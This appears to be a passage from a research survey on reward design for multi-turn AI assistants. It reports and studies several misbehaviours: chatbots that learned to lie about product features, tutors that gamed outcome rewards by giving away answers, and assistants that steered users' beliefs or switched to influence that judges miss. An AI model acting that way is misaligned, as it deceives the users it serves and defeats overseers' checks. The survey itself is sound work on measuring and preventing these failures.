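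Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer needs 8K resolution and no television in the shop has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one model has 8K and the customer is 90% sure of it, the foresight value of the lie is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Telling the truth is worth 0 because the customer buys nothing, so training on forecasts favours the lie. With hindsight, the lie is worth −1 and the truth is still worth 0, so training favours the truth.

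This can still work when the world model makes mistakes. If it wrongly gave the television a 20% chance of having 8K, the lie would be worth −0.6, still less than the truth. More importantly, the chatbot can't increase that 20% by being more persuasive.

### Simulated shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly in a simulated shop with three options in each product category. The chatbot can see every option's features and price, while the customer has one essential requirement and has to ask. To collect training data, the researchers had a large model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customer:

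1. The customer talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. After each conversation, it chooses one of the options or buys nothing.
3. In the hindsight version, it then learns whether its purchase meets the requirement.
4. It says which shop gave the better service, and training favours that shop's conversation.

The researchers also calculated a *true utility*, which they did not use in training. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, trained with PPO and with DPO.

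| Algorithm | When the customer rates | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | With hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | With hindsight from a smaller world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | With hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but true utility fell. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked and to play down their faults. Training on hindsight feedback made utility positive, even when the outcomes were simulated by the same small model the chatbot was trained from. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern.

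The improvement carried over slightly to other tasks. On a sycophancy test, where lower is better, Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight. Its average accuracy on a set of hallucination tests was 0.44, 0.43 and 0.50, in the same order.

### Two hundred people and one chatbot each

The researchers then had 200 people shop with Llama-3-8B, half with a version trained on immediate ratings and half with a version trained with hindsight. Each person received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

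| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings barely differ, so a developer who collected only those would see no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss deception that matters to people. The study provides more limited evidence about training, because simulated customers supplied all the training feedback. Participants also received prewritten replies and chose from three possible requests, so the chatbot had little chance to influence them over several turns.

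In a separate check of the simulated customer, 30 people judged each of 10 scenarios. The model chose the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to show that the model would react like a person to a more skilful chatbot.

### What the shopper never finds out

Hindsight feedback covers only the consequences that the judge sees. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers have them, at \$950 and \$770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentions only the \$950 one and calls it the only suitable option. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust and has no reason to complain. True utility is $770/950$, or about 0.81, but the feedback doesn't show that the customer paid \$180 more than necessary.

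Customers who buy nothing learn nothing new, so a chatbot could avoid bad ratings by discouraging risky purchases, much as the filtered model of Williams and colleagues learned to talk users out of booking. Liang and colleagues don't report this behaviour, but their feedback would not reliably detect it. They also describe *oracle hindsight*, which gives the customer all the outcome information. It brought utility and satisfaction closer together in simulation, but people rarely learn that much about the options they rejected.

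The judge must also wait long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that showing $N$ steps of consequences leaves an error of at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

in the comparison of two policies, where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the unseen steps could change the comparison by about 3.1 after 10 steps, out of a possible 10, and by less than 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the judge's preferences stay fixed, which is the assumption that steering violates when it changes what a user wants.

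### Rating a question after the answer to it

Hindsight can also reward a good reply that looks poor at first. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that language models rarely ask for clarification because raters see only one reply at a time. To these raters, a complete answer looks better than a clarifying question, even if the answer misreads the user's request.

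The method uses factual questions to which different people had given different correct answers. Each answer is assigned to a simulated user. When the assistant asks for clarification, each user replies with their assigned answer in mind, and a second model then answers the original question. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they had in mind. For example, if a direct answer suits three users out of five and a clarifying question leads to the right answer for four, training favors the question. In a tie, it favors the direct answer.

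The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for how well the final answers matched those that users had in mind. F1 penalises both wrong answers and missing ones. The last three columns are for models that always ask.

| Model | Answers directly | Imitates example questions | Then trained on single-reply ratings | Then trained on later answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
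| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The single-reply ratings came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons, but they clearly improved only one of the three models. Ratings based on the later answer improved all three, by 4.4 to 5.6 points more than the single-reply ratings did.

Some of this gain may not carry over to real users. The simulated user knows the correct answer, whereas someone who asks a factual question usually doesn't. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still give a hint. Such hints might explain why asking helped even on questions with only one correct answer, where Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked.

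Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering asked 56% of the time and scored only 24.3. It still made the right choice for 61.9% of questions, compared with 55.4% for random choices that asked equally often. Answering directly counted as the right choice only when the question was clear and the model's direct answer was correct.

The standard for success is fixed in advance, as it is with CollabLLM's simulated later turns, so the assistant gets no extra reward for persuading the user to accept a wrong answer.

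### The disagreement with MONA

In response to Liang and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues regard the deception in RLHS as single-step reward hacking, which they accept that MONA cannot fix. They worry that rating a reply by its consequences can also reinforce it for bringing about whatever consequences the judge likes. In their loan task, reward hacking returned when the approval came from a frozen model's later decision.

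The two sets of results are compatible because the assistant can affect the two outcomes in different ways. A chatbot can change which television someone buys, but not whether that television has 8K resolution, so hindsight corrected a false forecast. In the loan case, the decisions marked correct followed the applicant's nationality. The assistant could exploit that flaw, so hindsight rewarded a forbidden strategy.

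Liang and colleagues expect hindsight to improve as AI becomes more capable, because world models will become more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues worry that more capable systems may find strategies people don't understand, so that a good-looking outcome may come from a hack. They prefer forecasts for such systems, combined with *scalable oversight*, methods that help people evaluate work they could not judge unaided. Neither group tested its method on the other's problem, so the experiments don't show which danger would be greater for an assistant in ordinary use.

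### A satisfied user or a well-received report

In the report example, what the judge learns matters more than whether the feedback uses foresight or hindsight. The first row gives the careful overseer's forecasts, and the other rows give what a judge would see afterward.

| What the judge goes by | ANSWER | ASK | STEER | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful forecast from the first reply | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | ASK |
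| The user's rating at the end of the chat | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | STEER |
| How the readers received the report | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | ASK |

A judge who sees only the end of the chat has more information than the forecaster but makes a worse choice, because the extra information is the user's reaction, which the misleading claim has already changed. The readers never saw that claim, so their response is independent evidence. *Future-as-Label* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that predict events, between a language model judge, which re-evaluates what the predictor already knew, and the event itself, which adds new information.

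It also matters who the judge is. In RLHS, the customer who heard the chatbot's claims also rates it. This works because the customer's requirement is fixed and a missing feature is hard to explain away. Similarly, a user whose readers send back the summary will probably stop believing that a summary was enough. But if the assistant had convinced the user that they deserved a rest and should not care what the readers thought, the rejection might not lower the user's rating. An outside judge with the same information could still score the reply at 0.2.

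An outside judge is not enough when all its evidence comes from the chat. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026), a judge model reads a complete tutoring conversation and gives one point for each of five qualities, such as stimulating curiosity. The conversation shows how the simulated student responded, but not whether the student can do anything new afterwards. An assistant could earn these points by drawing enthusiastic replies from a student who has learned little.

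Real outcomes also depend on luck. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) points out that feedback based only on outcomes reinforces a lucky success as much as a confident one. If the readers happen to want a summary, STEER gets a high score even though the assistant had no grounds for its claim. Rare luck should average out over many conversations, but some bad advice usually turns out well. If most people who skip a dose of medication feel fine, a judge who sees only the outcomes will usually approve of the advice to skip it. The rare disasters would have to count very heavily to offset that approval. A judge of the reply itself could object to the missing warning every time.

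### Outside judges with hindsight

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same judge with and without hindsight. Agents performed household tasks in a text game or bought products in a simulated shop. A frozen model scored each action after seeing either only the events up to that point or the whole attempt, and training added this score to the usual reward for success. The table gives the success rates of a small Qwen model after training.

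| Question to the judge | What the judge sees | Household tasks (%) | Shopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| Did this action help? | Events so far | 78.3 | 66.6 |
| Did this action help? | The whole attempt | 82.9 | 71.4 |
| Will the task succeed? | Events so far | 79.0 | 67.7 |
| Will the task succeed? | The whole attempt | 69.3 | 68.3 |

Hindsight helped when the judge assessed each action's contribution. In one attempt to put a heated mug in a cabinet, the judge without hindsight gave 0.79 for putting the cold mug away and 0.20 for opening the microwave. Seeing the whole attempt lowered the first score to 0.60 and raised the second to 0.76. Opening the microwave is like asking a clarifying question, because its value appears only later. When the judge predicted success instead, with hindsight it mostly gave every action in an attempt the same score, and results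 on the household tasks were worse than without a judge.

This arrangement is close to the semi-myopia Ngo discussed. The result supports hindsight as a way of assigning credit, but it provides no evidence about manipulation, because the tasks have no user to influence and the program checks for success.

A tutoring experiment comes closer to the problem. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor on conversations with a simulated student. After each conversation, the student attempted the maths problem several times, and the share of correct answers became the outcome reward, $r_{\text{sol}}$. Separate judges read the conversation for helpfulness and for whether the tutor had given away the answer. The full reward was

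$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}})$$

where $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 otherwise. At $\lambda = 0.75$, a tutor who gives away the answer and gets the student to 80% earns only 0.05 if a judge objects. An acceptable conversation that gets the student to 50% earns 0.5.

| Training reward | Gain in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that give away the answer (%) |
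|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| Outcome only | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| Outcome and judges, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| Outcome and judges, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| Judges only | 7.6 | 3.4 |

The outcome reward alone shows the danger that Farquhar and colleagues describe. The student can still see the conversation when it attempts the problem, so the tutor can earn the reward by stating the answer. The judges prevented most of this because they assessed how the tutor got the result. With judges alone, the student improved less than with the original model, although some of the original model's gain also came from giving answers away.

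The combination looks promising for dialogue, but it doesn't remove the incentive to steer, because every reply shares the reward for the whole conversation. Here, the problem's fixed answer and the judges' checks on the tutor's methods protect the student. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used no real students, and they acknowledge that measuring learning would require a later test of whether students can apply what they were taught.

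Such a test would be harder to satisfy by giving away an answer, but it would provide feedback much less often. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, describes a trade-off in which frequent rewards are easier to learn from but also easier to exploit, while delayed outcomes are closer to learning but noisy. It also cites a five-month high school trial in which students did better on an unassisted final exam when a system adapted the order of their practice problems than when the order was fixed. The exam measured what students could do without the tutor, which student satisfaction and transcripts can't show.

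## What each design costs on tasks that need several turns

Designs that prevent steering also lose some useful work, and how much depends on the task. A good early reply may help through what the user says next, the quality of later work or a change in the user, and the designs treat these three routes differently.

### How much performance models lose in conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse language models do when a request arrives in pieces. The researchers split up 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including coding, maths and summaries, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The 15 models tested scored an average of 39% lower than when they got the whole instruction at once.

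Rewording explains little of the loss. When the models received all the pieces as bullet points in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. The scoring favoured the conversations because each one got credit for its best answer at any turn, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version.

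Newer models seem to lose somewhat less. Laban's team repeated the test on GPT-5 and later models and found an average drop of 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. These are point differences, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentages.

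Scores also fall in other settings. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports the same effect for questions that require several facts, with and without a search tool. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 afterwards, although follow-up questions may be harder. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 68.6% by the second follow-up. Part of that drop may come from the judge not seeing the results of earlier tool calls.

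All these figures come from comparing ways of giving a model information. They suggest how much models could gain on such tasks from better multi-turn training, but they don't show how much of that gain requires rewarding a reply for what happens in later turns.

How much each design lowers performance on tasks that need several turns depends on where the loss arises. Laban and colleagues found that models often guess missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it. In one test, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when one message gave all the details and 59.1 when they were spread over several turns. Restating all the details in a final message raised the second score only to 76.6, so the remaining 14-point gap presumably reflects what the model had already written.

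Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but made 195 of 1,329 successes fail. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average across all tasks. They rose by 22.3 points for software commands but fell by 13.3 for coding, where earlier replies probably contained useful work. The user's messages stayed the same, so none of these changes came from influencing the user.

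*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. If that gap is the larger cause, clarifying questions matter more, but if the larger cause is the model's tendency to stick to its own earlier replies, a developer can train the last reply alone.

### RLSTA: training towards the model's own single-turn answers

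Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, take the second approach. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Single-Turn Anchors (RLSTA), uses the fact that a model often can solve a problem when it gets all the information at once:

1. The researchers split maths problems into pieces and record conversations in which the user supplies one piece per turn.
2. They keep the conversations after which the model answers correctly less often than it does with the full problem in one message.
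3. The model writes several final replies to each conversation.
4. Each reply earns a reward for correctness and a smaller one for resembling what the original model would have written in answer to the full problem.

The smaller reward is

$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{|m|} \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(m_t \mid i^{\text{full}}, m_{<t}\right)\right)^{1/|m|}$$

where $m$ is the reply, $m_t$ is its $t$-th token, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $i^{\text{full}}$ combines all the user's pieces. The formula averages how likely the original model finds each token. Suppose a reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Its reward is about 0.87. If the middle token repeats an outdated number and has a probability of 0.1, the reward drops to about 0.43.

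The table gives accuracy in percent. The "corrected" column is for conversations in which the user first gives wrong facts and then corrects them.

| Model and training | Maths, facts added | Code, facts added | Maths, facts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.8 | 31.2 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 80.3 | 33.6 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLSTA | 85.7 | 35.0 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 77.2 | 37.0 | 81.4 |
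| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 83.9 | 47.2 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLSTA | 90.3 | 55.2 | 89.8 |

Rewarding correct answers after a real conversation produced much of the improvement, and the comparison with single-turn answers usually added more. The models trained only on maths but also improved at coding. A version without the correctness reward did about as well as the full method, which matters for tasks where no program can check the answer.

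RLSTA needs no user ratings because the user contributes only facts. It trains only the last reply, so the assistant gets no reward for preparing the user for a later one. It is in effect an own-turn reward with a better standard than the user's immediate reaction. It recovers performance because the model can already solve these tasks, but its own earlier text makes it fail. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors, and it traced more than 70–90% of them to earlier replies. That share is much larger than Li and colleagues' average gain of 2.7 points would suggest, but Chen and colleagues looked only at failures on problems the model could usually solve in one turn.

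In a comparison of RLSTA with CollabLLM on maths problems revealed over several turns, the original Llama model scored 44.3%, the CollabLLM version 43.3% and the RLSTA version 65.4%. This is weak evidence against rewarding later turns, because the simulated user eventually supplied every fact, so the assistant gained little by asking questions.

The same assumption limits RLSTA. It doesn't teach a model to ask for information the user would never volunteer, and it can't raise performance far above what the model achieves in one turn. It could do harm in tutoring, because the natural single-turn answer to a student's combined messages is the solution the tutor should withhold. For emotional support or a change of habit, no single reply could replace weeks of conversation.

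RLSTA also uses the user's messages as written. If an earlier reply has led the user to write that a summary is enough, the combined request is for a summary. Like other own-turn rewards, RLSTA then trains the model to go along with a mistaken user.

### Five tasks

When a request is vague, a good answer depends on information the user supplies later. Rating each turn by itself tends to favour the early guesses that Laban and colleagues describe. CollabLLM's results suggest that a window of one or two turns is usually long enough to reward a clarifying question, and an overseer can approve of the question without waiting for later turns. Giving up user ratings does the least harm on this kind of task.

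When a user and an assistant write a long document together, much of a turn's value lies in its effect on later work. A sound outline makes later chapters easier to write, and a careless edit may go unnoticed until the end. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured such damage with pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a set of accounts by category and merging it again. After 20 edits, the three best of 19 models had lost an average of about 25% of the content.

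A short window can miss this kind of difference. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. An overseer might miss it too, because GPT-5.4's scores as a judge explained at most a quarter of the variation in a measure built for each document type. An exact check after every edit would catch lost content in the turn where it was lost, so this part of the task needs no look-ahead, although choosing a good outline does. The experiment had no co-author and ran each edit as a separate session, so it shows how errors build up but provides no evidence about steering.

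A tutor is supposed to change the user, but own-turn ratings undervalue a hard exercise, and a frozen baseline removes the reward for learning unless the developer lets the student's knowledge change. A later test can restore that reward, but it may distinguish poorly between good and bad tutoring. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), competent tutors raised their students' scores on a transfer measure by 0.19 to 0.29. Tutors that gave away the answer in 83–93% of conversations still raised them by 0.13 to 0.14, because students learned a good deal from their own attempts. *PEARL* (2026) instead has a judge assess the teaching directly, scoring complete lessons for accuracy, giving away answers, emotional support and several other qualities, although the judge also sees how the student reacted.

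Emotional support also aims at a change in the user, but relief can come within a single turn. Own-turn rewards may therefore lose less here than in tutoring, as the results of MICA suggest. They miss slower effects, such as the trust that lets someone raise a painful subject in the fifth turn. If the developer holds the user's mood at baseline, the reward ignores most of what the user came for. If the developer holds only dependence on the assistant at baseline, the reward counts comfort again, including false comfort. An overseer can object to a lie, but would find it harder to predict which honest reply will help.

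When a user wants to change a habit, their ratings can conflict with their original request. Suppose a person asks for help to stop smoking and, ten days later, badly wants a cigarette. They might rate permission to smoke at 9 and a suggestion to wait ten minutes at 5. An own-turn reward would then be higher for giving permission, and so would the reward from a longer window, unless the window includes the later regret. The original request is a better standard here than in most tasks because the person made it for moments like this, although people can change their minds for good reasons.

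When an assistant helps someone quit smoking, most of the change happens outside the conversation. A record of cigarettes smoked would be more useful than the person's rating of the assistant, since the assistant could improve the rating by convincing them that they had only wanted to cut down slightly. An overseer could approve of well-supported advice but can't tell from one reply whether the person will still be smoking months later.

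The table shows whether each design still rewards a good early reply for its later benefit. The entries for habit change are inferences, because none of the experiments described so far trained an assistant to help users change their habits.

| Design | Vague request | Long document | Tutoring | Emotional support | Habit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Source of value* | Later information | Later quality | Change in the user | Change in the user | Change in the user |
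| User ratings, whole conversation | Yes | Yes | If the student notices it | Yes | If the user still wants it |
| Own-turn user rating | No | No | Rarely | Partly | No |
| Reward window | Yes, if short delays suffice | Partly | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
| Counterfactual user state | Yes, if messages may change | Yes | Only if knowledge may change | Only if mood may change | Partly, using the original wish |
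| Overseer approval | Yes | If foreseen | If foreseen | If foreseen | If foreseen |
| Hindsight from independent evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a later test | Hard to obtain | Yes, with a record of behaviour |
| RLSTA | No, trains the last reply | No, trains the last reply | No | No | No |

### Information from the user and changes caused by the assistant

The difficulty common to these cases is easiest to see by splitting the second rating in a two-turn conversation into three parts:

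$$r_2 = B + I + S$$

$B$ is the rating the second reply would get with no new information and no change in the user. $I$ is how much the user's information adds to that rating, and $S$ is how much the assistant adds by changing the user. In the report example, ASK has $B = 0.4$, $I = 0.5$ and $S = 0$, while STEER has $B = 0.3$, $I = 0$ and $S = 0.7$. The split is only approximate when one message contains both information and influence.

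A rule that receives only the total $r_2$ must give $I$ and $S$ the same weight. Any weight above zero therefore rewards the steering along with the question, and a weight of zero rewards neither.

A developer can avoid this by estimating $S$ and removing it, or by scoring success against something the user's opinion cannot change, which makes $S$ zero from the start. The developer can also have an overseer distinguish questions from unsupported claims.

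In tutoring, emotional support and habit change, $S$ contains the benefit, so the reward also has to draw on something that separates a good lesson from a false one, such as a test, the facts or a judgement of the reasons the tutor gave.

The running example's results follow the same pattern.

| Training signal | Choice | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings over the whole conversation | STEER | 0.2 |
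| Window with at least one later turn | STEER | 0.2 |
| Own-turn rating | ANSWER | 0.5 |
| Own-turn rating and a bonus above 0.3 for the information gained | ASK | 0.9 |
| Counterfactual user, standards held | ASK | 0.9 |
| Counterfactual user, standards and message held | ANSWER | 0.5 |
| Whole-conversation ratings and a penalty for false beliefs, weight above 0.4 | ASK | 0.9 |
| Careful overseer | ASK | 0.9 |
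| Careful overseer and first rating, equal weights | ANSWER or ASK | 0.5 or 0.9 |
| Convinced overseer | STEER | 0.2 |
| Hindsight, user's final rating | STEER | 0.2 |
| Hindsight, readers' response | ASK | 0.9 |

### Combined designs

No single design covers all five tasks, but some combinations cover more tasks than any of their component designs does alone. Researchers have tested several of these combinations, but most of the tests didn't measure whether the assistant steered its user.

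| Combination | Tests so far | Did they measure steering of the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Own-turn reward and overseer approval | Programming and loan tasks with two steps (MONA) | No, the tasks had no user |
| Look-ahead on checked task success, without user ratings | Simulated conversations (ITPO; CollabLLM, with added points for interactivity) | No |
| Correct answers and holding back when information is missing | Instructions split over several turns | No |
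| Student's later success and judges of the teaching | Simulated tutoring | Only whether the tutor gave away answers |
| Whole-conversation judge who knows the user's goal | Simulated training, then a study with people | No |
| Own-turn user rating and look-ahead on checked success | None of the experiments above | |

Own-turn rewards combined with overseer approval suit short tasks where an expert can recognise a good step, and are weakest where even experts disagree about what will help.

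Look-ahead rewards based on checked success have the best support for vague requests with a definite goal. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) adds a reward for abstaining. Its models kept about 75% of their single-turn performance on average when information arrived in pieces, compared with about 60% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. RLSTA reached a similar level, and slightly exceeded it when its instructions also told the model to abstain. Neither method needs the user's approval, but both would be hard to apply to emotional support, which has no answer to check.

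Leaving out ratings altogether also discards honest complaints about tone, length or confusion. A developer could instead count each rating only toward its own turn and let only checked success count across turns. In the report example, if real benefit stands in for checked success and has the same weight as the rating, the first replies would earn 1.1 for ANSWER, 1.2 for ASK and 0.6 for STEER. ASK earns the most as long as the weight on success is above 0.75 times the weight on the rating. This combination looks promising for documents and requests with a fixed goal, but it still rewards flattery, and it fails if the assistant can pass the check without succeeding.

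The tutoring work of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues offers a way to keep good results from offsetting an assistant's bad methods. Under their ordinary reward formula, a high enough solve rate can partly make up for a judge's objection. Their "hard" version replaces the whole reward with a fixed penalty when the judge objects, so a higher solve rate doesn't raise the reward. A similar veto on unsupported persuasion would be simple to add, but it would work only as well as the judge. The filtering experiments of Williams and colleagues show that a model can switch to a form of influence the judge doesn't notice.

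*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) tested the design in which the judge knows the user's goal. Two language models scored each complete conversation against a goal fixed in advance, and the simulated user gave no ratings. In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58% of comparisons with the original assistant. An assistant trained with a model prompted to play the user won 51%, no better than chance. Look-ahead can therefore help real people without using their ratings, provided that the simulated users are realistic. The judges still read the simulated user's reactions, so the assistant could have raised its score by winning that user over.

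### An experiment that measures both sides

Most studies of multi-turn training measure task success but not influence on the user, while Williams and colleagues measured harmful influence, using tasks designed to reward it. Comparing the designs fairly would require one experiment that measures both.

A comparison of these designs would train copies of one model from the same opening situations and for the same amount of training, each with a different reward: whole-conversation ratings, own-turn ratings, a short window, a counterfactual user, overseer approval, independent hindsight, or own-turn ratings with checked success. Every copy would train on its own conversations, because Gao and colleagues found that this alone improves later turns. Including an RLSTA version would show how much performance can be recovered without any look-ahead.

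Each of the five tasks would need a measure of success that the assistant can't improve just by persuading the user. A goal hidden from the assistant would work for vague requests, a check of the finished text for documents, and a later test taken without help for tutoring. Emotional support and habit change would need a follow-up after days or weeks, without the assistant present.

Half the situations would give the assistant a chance to steer the user, for example by lowering the user's standards. The other half would give it a good reason to change the user's mind, such as a mistake that affects the task. Without the second half, an assistant that never corrected anyone would look perfect.

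To measure influence, the researchers would ask users privately about several relevant views before and after the conversation, and keep the answers out of training. A control group would talk to an assistant that gives plain, accurate information. For view $k$, let $\Delta b_k$ be the average change among users of the trained assistant, $\Delta c_k$ the average change in the control group, and $u_k$ the share of conversations in which independent judges find no good reason for the difference. The unwarranted shift over $K$ views is then

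$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k\,\lvert \Delta b_k - \Delta c_k \rvert$$

Suppose users' confidence that a summary is enough rises from 0.2 to 0.8 with the trained assistant and from 0.2 to 0.3 in the control group. If the assistant gave no good reason in any conversation, the whole difference of 0.5 counts toward $U$. A second view shifts by 0.4 more than in the control group, but none of that counts because the assistant caused it by correcting a mistake. With these two views, $U$ is 0.25. The measure also detects omissions. If the control group learns about a risk that the trained assistant leaves out, the two groups' views differ even though the trained assistant's users never changed their minds.

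The judges would need the facts of each situation and should not know which reward had trained the assistant. They could still be persuaded by a bad argument, so the researchers would include some conversations with known errors to measure how often that happens. Chance differences between the groups also make $U$ positive, and a second control group would show how large $U$ is when nobody is steering.

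Simulated users could narrow down the designs. Suh and colleagues' results suggest training with simulators based on real users and testing with different simulators. The final comparison would need human participants and harmless topics, such as how long a report should be, and the researchers would need to explain afterwards what they had tested. It would also need many participants, since even with 283 people the win rates had margins of error of about four points.

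Comparing whole-conversation ratings with own-turn ratings would show how much success and how much unwarranted shift come from counting later ratings. Comparing own-turn ratings with and without checked success would show how much of the lost success a developer can recover, and whether the unwarranted shift also returns.
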